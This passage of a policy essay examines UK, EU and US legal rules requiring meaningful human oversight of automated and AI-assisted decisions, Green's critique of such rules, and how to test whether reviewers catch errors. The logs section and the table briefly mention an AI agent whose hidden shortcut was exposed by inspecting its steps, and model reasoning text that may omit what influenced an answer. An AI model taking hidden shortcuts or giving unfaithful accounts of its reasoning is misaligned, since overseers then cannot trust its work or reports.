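The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR so that a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, describes the safeguards that took effect on 5 February 2026 for significant automated decisions. People can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even when AI strongly influenced the outcome.

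Many government systems are only partly automated, as Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) point out in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, so the definition matters a great deal. A generous definition would let an agency reduce what it owes the public by adding a hurried reviewer.

The Act does little to define meaningful human involvement beyond requiring organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can add detail by regulation. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an opinion piece published before the Bill became law, warned that ministers could use this power to waive restrictions where people cannot practicably influence a system.

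In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says that employers must apply human involvement to every job candidate, including those with low scores. Helping to design the scoring model is not enough. Otherwise, a manager who reads only the top 20 applications could catch candidates the system has overrated but would never see the ones it has wrongly rejected.

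EU regulators take a similar view. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) goes further by defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Reviewers could be attentive, well trained and free to disagree, and still not meet that definition if their involvement did not improve decisions.

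Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered this question in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for clearer law on automated decisions and says that merely having a human in the loop is not enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the permission, power and time to act on that view.

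That kind of independence is a hard standard to meet. Physicians in the heart-sound trial reached their own answers before they saw the AI's, but many then abandoned correct ones.

The committee also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these organisations would have to fully explain what they use the system for, which is different from explaining why it gave a particular result. The proposals have no legal force. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments.

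Huq sees another route through the courts. In a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the right question. Huq argues that an authority relying on AI should therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. For a tool like OxRec, that might mean recalculating a few scores by hand.

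Such a case is hard to win because judges will normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. Huq notes that Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks the standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. Even so, a claimant would first have to discover that AI had contributed to the decision.

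### An American test for medical software

A 2016 US federal statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that meets all the conditions avoids oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gives companies a commercial reason to make their products less opaque.

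The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, describes what a clinician should be able to see, including the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, a plain-language account of its logic, the data behind it and its validation results. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient and any data that is missing or looks wrong. In an emergency, a clinician may not have time to review any of this.

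The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the mammogram and skin-cancer tools in the experiments could not qualify, however good their explanations were. For software that can qualify, the test is whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. A company need not show that they do so or that they catch more errors as a result. In Kim's experiment, most people never opened a source, although each was one click away.

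The revised guidance also relaxed an earlier position. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules just because the software offers a single option instead of a list. That is sensible when there is only one good option, but the clinician may need to check whether that is the case.

Some American states require only that a person be present. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes two state laws from 2025. Virginia's forbids AI to make critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement, and Kentucky's makes human review depend on the risk or the use.

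### Reasoning text and agents' logs

None of these statutes explicitly requires that reviewers see a model's reasoning text. The text might count as an interpretation tool under Article 14, or as part of the "basis" of a recommendation under the American test. But if it leaves out what influenced the answer, showing it to reviewers could make it harder for them to interpret the answer correctly.

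The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Providers must describe any mechanisms that help deployers collect and interpret the logs, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. If an agent were part of a high-risk system, the commands it ran and the files it opened would plausibly count as events, though this is not explicit in the Act.

The six-month rule requires deployers to keep only logs "under their control", so a hospital that uses a closed model may have only a summary of the model's reasoning to keep. Deployers must store the logs, but no rule requires a reviewer to read them before approving the work. That would be hard to insist on when even a short question can produce 90 messages between agents. These duties also would not apply to most agents that write code or analyse data in a laboratory, because they are not high-risk systems.

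### Setting the duties against the evidence

The table sets each duty beside what experiments and real cases suggest about it.

| Duty | What it makes visible | To whom | Has showing it improved judgments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy and known limits | Deployer | Unclear. Physicians told of a 96% accuracy figure kept following a system that had begun to fail |
| AI Act, Article 14: interpretation | Tools for reading an output | Reviewer | Slightly on average, and more when reviewers can check the reasons themselves |
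| AI Act, Article 14: automation bias | The tendency to over-rely | Reviewer | Unclear. Trained physicians still reasoned less well with flawed advice |
| AI Act, Article 26: logs | Recorded events | Deployer, which can pass them to authorities | Little direct evidence. Inspecting an agent's steps exposed a hidden shortcut in one laboratory |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected | Real cases suggest that people could correct mistakes about themselves |
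| GDPR, Article 15 | How the system used the person's data | Person affected | As for Article 86 |
| UK safeguards | Information about a significant automated decision | Person affected | As for Article 86 |
| FDA test | The basis of a recommendation | Clinician | Mixed. Dermatologists gained a little from reasons, primary care physicians not clearly |

The legal requirements only partly match what has helped people in experiments. Warnings about individual outputs improved physicians' reasoning, and links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but none of these laws specifically requires either. Article 14 lets providers choose their methods, so a company could offer a well-tested warning light or a list of factors that nobody understands, and describe either as help with interpretation.

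The evidence on whether explanations help affected people comes from cases such as MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal, where nobody compared people who received an explanation with people who did not. But accuracy is only part of the case for a right to an explanation, because someone who has lost a benefit has a claim to know why, even if the decision was correct.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

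Ben Green's 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some protected officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a tool the public would not otherwise accept by pointing to the official who has the final say. When the tool goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

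Whether a weak reviewer does harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and a reviewer corrects 30% of the errors without changing any right answers. Errors fall to 14%, which is an improvement if the agency would have used the tool anyway. But suppose staff without the tool are wrong in only 10% of cases, and the agency adopts it only because having a reviewer makes it acceptable. The rule requiring review has then raised errors from 10% to 14%. Green worries about the second situation, while defenders of human oversight tend to have the first in mind.

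Green's claim about what people can do is disputable. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who had families' records and could disagree with the tool, followed its mistaken labels somewhat less often than its correct ones. Many of the experiments didn't give people the time or records a caseworker might have.

Other scholars accept much of the diagnosis but draw different conclusions. Crick summarises work by Johann Laux, who looks beyond the individual reviewer to the competence, information and incentives that an institution provides. On that view, a reviewer may fail because the employer has organised oversight badly, which Article 26 could address. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues point out that a person may be there for reasons other than correcting errors, such as to justify a decision, slow a process down or be answerable for it. An official who listens to a parent and explains a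 refusal can be useful even if she never catches a wrong score.

An agency that defends a tool by saying that a human overseer will catch its mistakes can't point to her other roles when she misses them.

### Requiring proof that reviewers catch errors

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it. The Joint Committee's proposal for prior approval of high-risk systems could include such a test, although its summary does not specify one. Crick also argues that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence.

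The EDPS definition suggests what the evidence would have to show. Let $a$ be the share of the system's outputs that are right, $C$ the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer puts right, and $R$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, oversight improves decisions when

$$(1-a)\,C > a\,R$$

If a system is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, the reviewer must spoil no more than about 3% of its right answers to avoid lowering overall accuracy. The people who judged used-car prices with an AI's advice would have failed this test by a wide margin.

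If missing an error is ten times as bad as spoiling a right answer, the same reviewer could spoil up to about 32% of right answers and still do more good than harm. Someone has to set that ratio before the test, and for decisions about children or prison, the choice is as much political as technical.

Testing the condition is harder than writing it down. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers this difficulty for rules such as Article 14. A checklist is cheap, but it may confirm only that an override button exists. An experiment can measure whether people use the button at the right moments, but it takes time and money, and the result may not apply to another workplace.

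A convincing experiment also needs a lot of errors. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. If they catch 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. When only 1% of outputs are wrong, it would take around 20,000 ordinary cases to get 200 errors, so testers would have to plant them. But if they fill half the queue with planted errors, reviewers will probably become more suspicious than they are at work, and the test will overstate the share of errors they normally catch.

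Airports partly solve this problem with software that occasionally inserts an image of a fictional weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on the result. It would need to repeat the test when the system changed, because a new version may make mistakes that reviewers have not learned to recognise.

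Planted errors test whether reviewers notice that something is wrong with a case. They would not have exposed a fault in the tool itself, such as OxRec's swapped formulas. To find such faults, a regulator or an auditor needs access that an individual reviewer could not use.
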